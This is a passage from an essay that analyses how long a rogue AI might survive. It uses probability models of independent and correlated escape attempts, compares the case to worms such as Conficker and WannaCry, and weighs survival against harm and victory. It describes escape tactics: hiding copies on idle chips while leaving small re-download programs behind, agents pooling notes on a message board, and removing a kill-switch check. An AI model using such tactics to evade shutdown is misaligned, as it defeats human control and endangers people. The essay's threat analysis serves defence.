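Even if nearly every rogue AI ended quickly, a single exception might matter a great deal. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that people might be unable to regain control once just one powerful system is loose. If each attempt has a chance p of lasting, and n attempts are independent, then

chance that at least one lasts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 100 independent attempts has a 2 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87 percent. The 2 percent is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. If each attempt has a 0.2 percent chance, the chance of at least one success falls to 18 percent.

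It depends just as much on whether the attempts are independent. Copies of one model, or different models facing the same security software, may succeed or fail for the same reason. In every row below, any single attempt has a 2 percent chance of lasting.

| How the 100 attempts are related | Chance that at least one lasts |
|---|---|
| Independent | 87% |
| 50 percent chance that one defense stops them all; otherwise each has a 4 percent chance | 49% |
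| 90 percent chance that one defense stops them all; otherwise each has a 20 percent chance | 10% |
| All succeed or fail together | 2% |

When attempts share weaknesses, it is less likely that at least one lasts, but more of them last if any do. The average number of attempts that last is two in every row. In the third row, there is a 90 percent chance that none last and a 10 percent chance that about twenty last at once.

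Learning from failed attempts changes these odds. Suppose the first attempt has a 2 percent chance of lasting, and defenders learn enough from each failure to cut the next attempt's chance by a twentieth. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts lasts is then about 33 percent, and further attempts barely raise it. If attackers learn instead, and each attempt's chance is a twentieth higher than the last, 37 attempts are enough to exceed the 87 percent chance that 100 attempts give at a constant 2 percent.

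It isn't obvious which side would learn faster. Companies can fix a flaw everywhere once they know about it, but many organizations install such fixes late. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, points out that copies of an AI can pool what each has learned. That helps only if a failing copy passes on its experience before it stops, as agents did in July by leaving notes on a message board. Terrorist groups that fail in their first year seldom leave their successors such a complete record.

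The calculation also depends on what counts as one attempt. If each of the roughly 1,200 agents on that board was an independent attempt with a 2 percent chance of lasting, at least one would almost certainly have lasted. The chance was only 2 percent if the whole episode counts as one attempt. The 2 percent figure is much closer to the truth, because the agents shared a model, a set of tasks and a developer who could switch them off.

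### Long-lived malware as a rival comparison

Computer worms may be a better guide than terrorist groups to how long a rogue AI would last, because worms copy themselves, need no supporters and have no leaders to arrest. Conficker began spreading through Windows computers in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it used. Security companies and researchers then worked together to take over the internet addresses it received instructions from, but it was still turning up on unpatched machines more than ten years later.

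The Conficker worm lasted because it ran unnoticed on ordinary computers and did no one enough damage to justify finding every copy. A large AI model takes up hundreds of thousands of times as much storage and needs expensive chips that other people want to use. People would also search much harder for a rogue AI that did serious damage than they do for an old worm.

Worms also show the danger of a shared weakness. In 2017, a researcher stopped most of the WannaCry outbreak on its first day by registering a web address that every copy checked before it ran. An AI agent might have noticed the problem and removed the check. Dubber and Lazar note that WannaCry and another 2017 worm, NotPetya, caused more than $14 billion in damage even though neither could adapt to what it found.

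They also describe a way for a large AI to gain some of the durability of small malware. It could install the full model only where there is spare capacity, such as idle chips or a neglected cryptocurrency farm, and leave tiny programs elsewhere that could download the model again later. The tiny programs might last as long as Conficker, but they would be useless if defenders found every place that stored the full model.

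Conficker lasted unusually long for malware, as ETA did for a terrorist group. People remember Conficker because it lasted, so a fair comparison would need a list of worms that includes the ones that died out in a week. The malware record supports the narrower conclusion that software can survive for many years after its makers lose interest, provided it is small and does little to provoke anyone.

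### Survival, harm and victory

Forecasts of how long a rogue AI would last are a poor guide to how dangerous it would be. A dormant copy on a forgotten disk could survive for twenty years without hurting anyone. An AI that acted quickly might do its worst damage early, just as the NotPetya malware did most of its damage within days.

A terrorist group can survive without winning, and few ever win. Metz finds that insurgencies built from scattered cells are harder to destroy than those organized like a state, but struggle to gather enough power to replace a government. A dispersed AI would face the same trade-off if scattering its copies left each with little computing power. To win, it would probably have to concentrate its resources in large data centers, where defenders could find them.

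*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) suggests that a struggle between people and superintelligent rogue AIs might be long, because power takes time to accumulate. In that case, an AI that started out weak would have to survive for years before it became dangerous. A human insurgency can hope that the government it is fighting will decay, but people would keep building better AI, so a rogue AI would also have to grow faster than its opponents improved.

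The measures that would shorten a rogue AI's survival are also partly different from those that would limit the harm it does. Monitoring cloud computing and stopping runs quickly would reduce how long it survives. Manual controls for power and water systems, which Dubber and Lazar recommend, would have little effect on its survival, but they would limit the damage whether it lasted two days or ten years.
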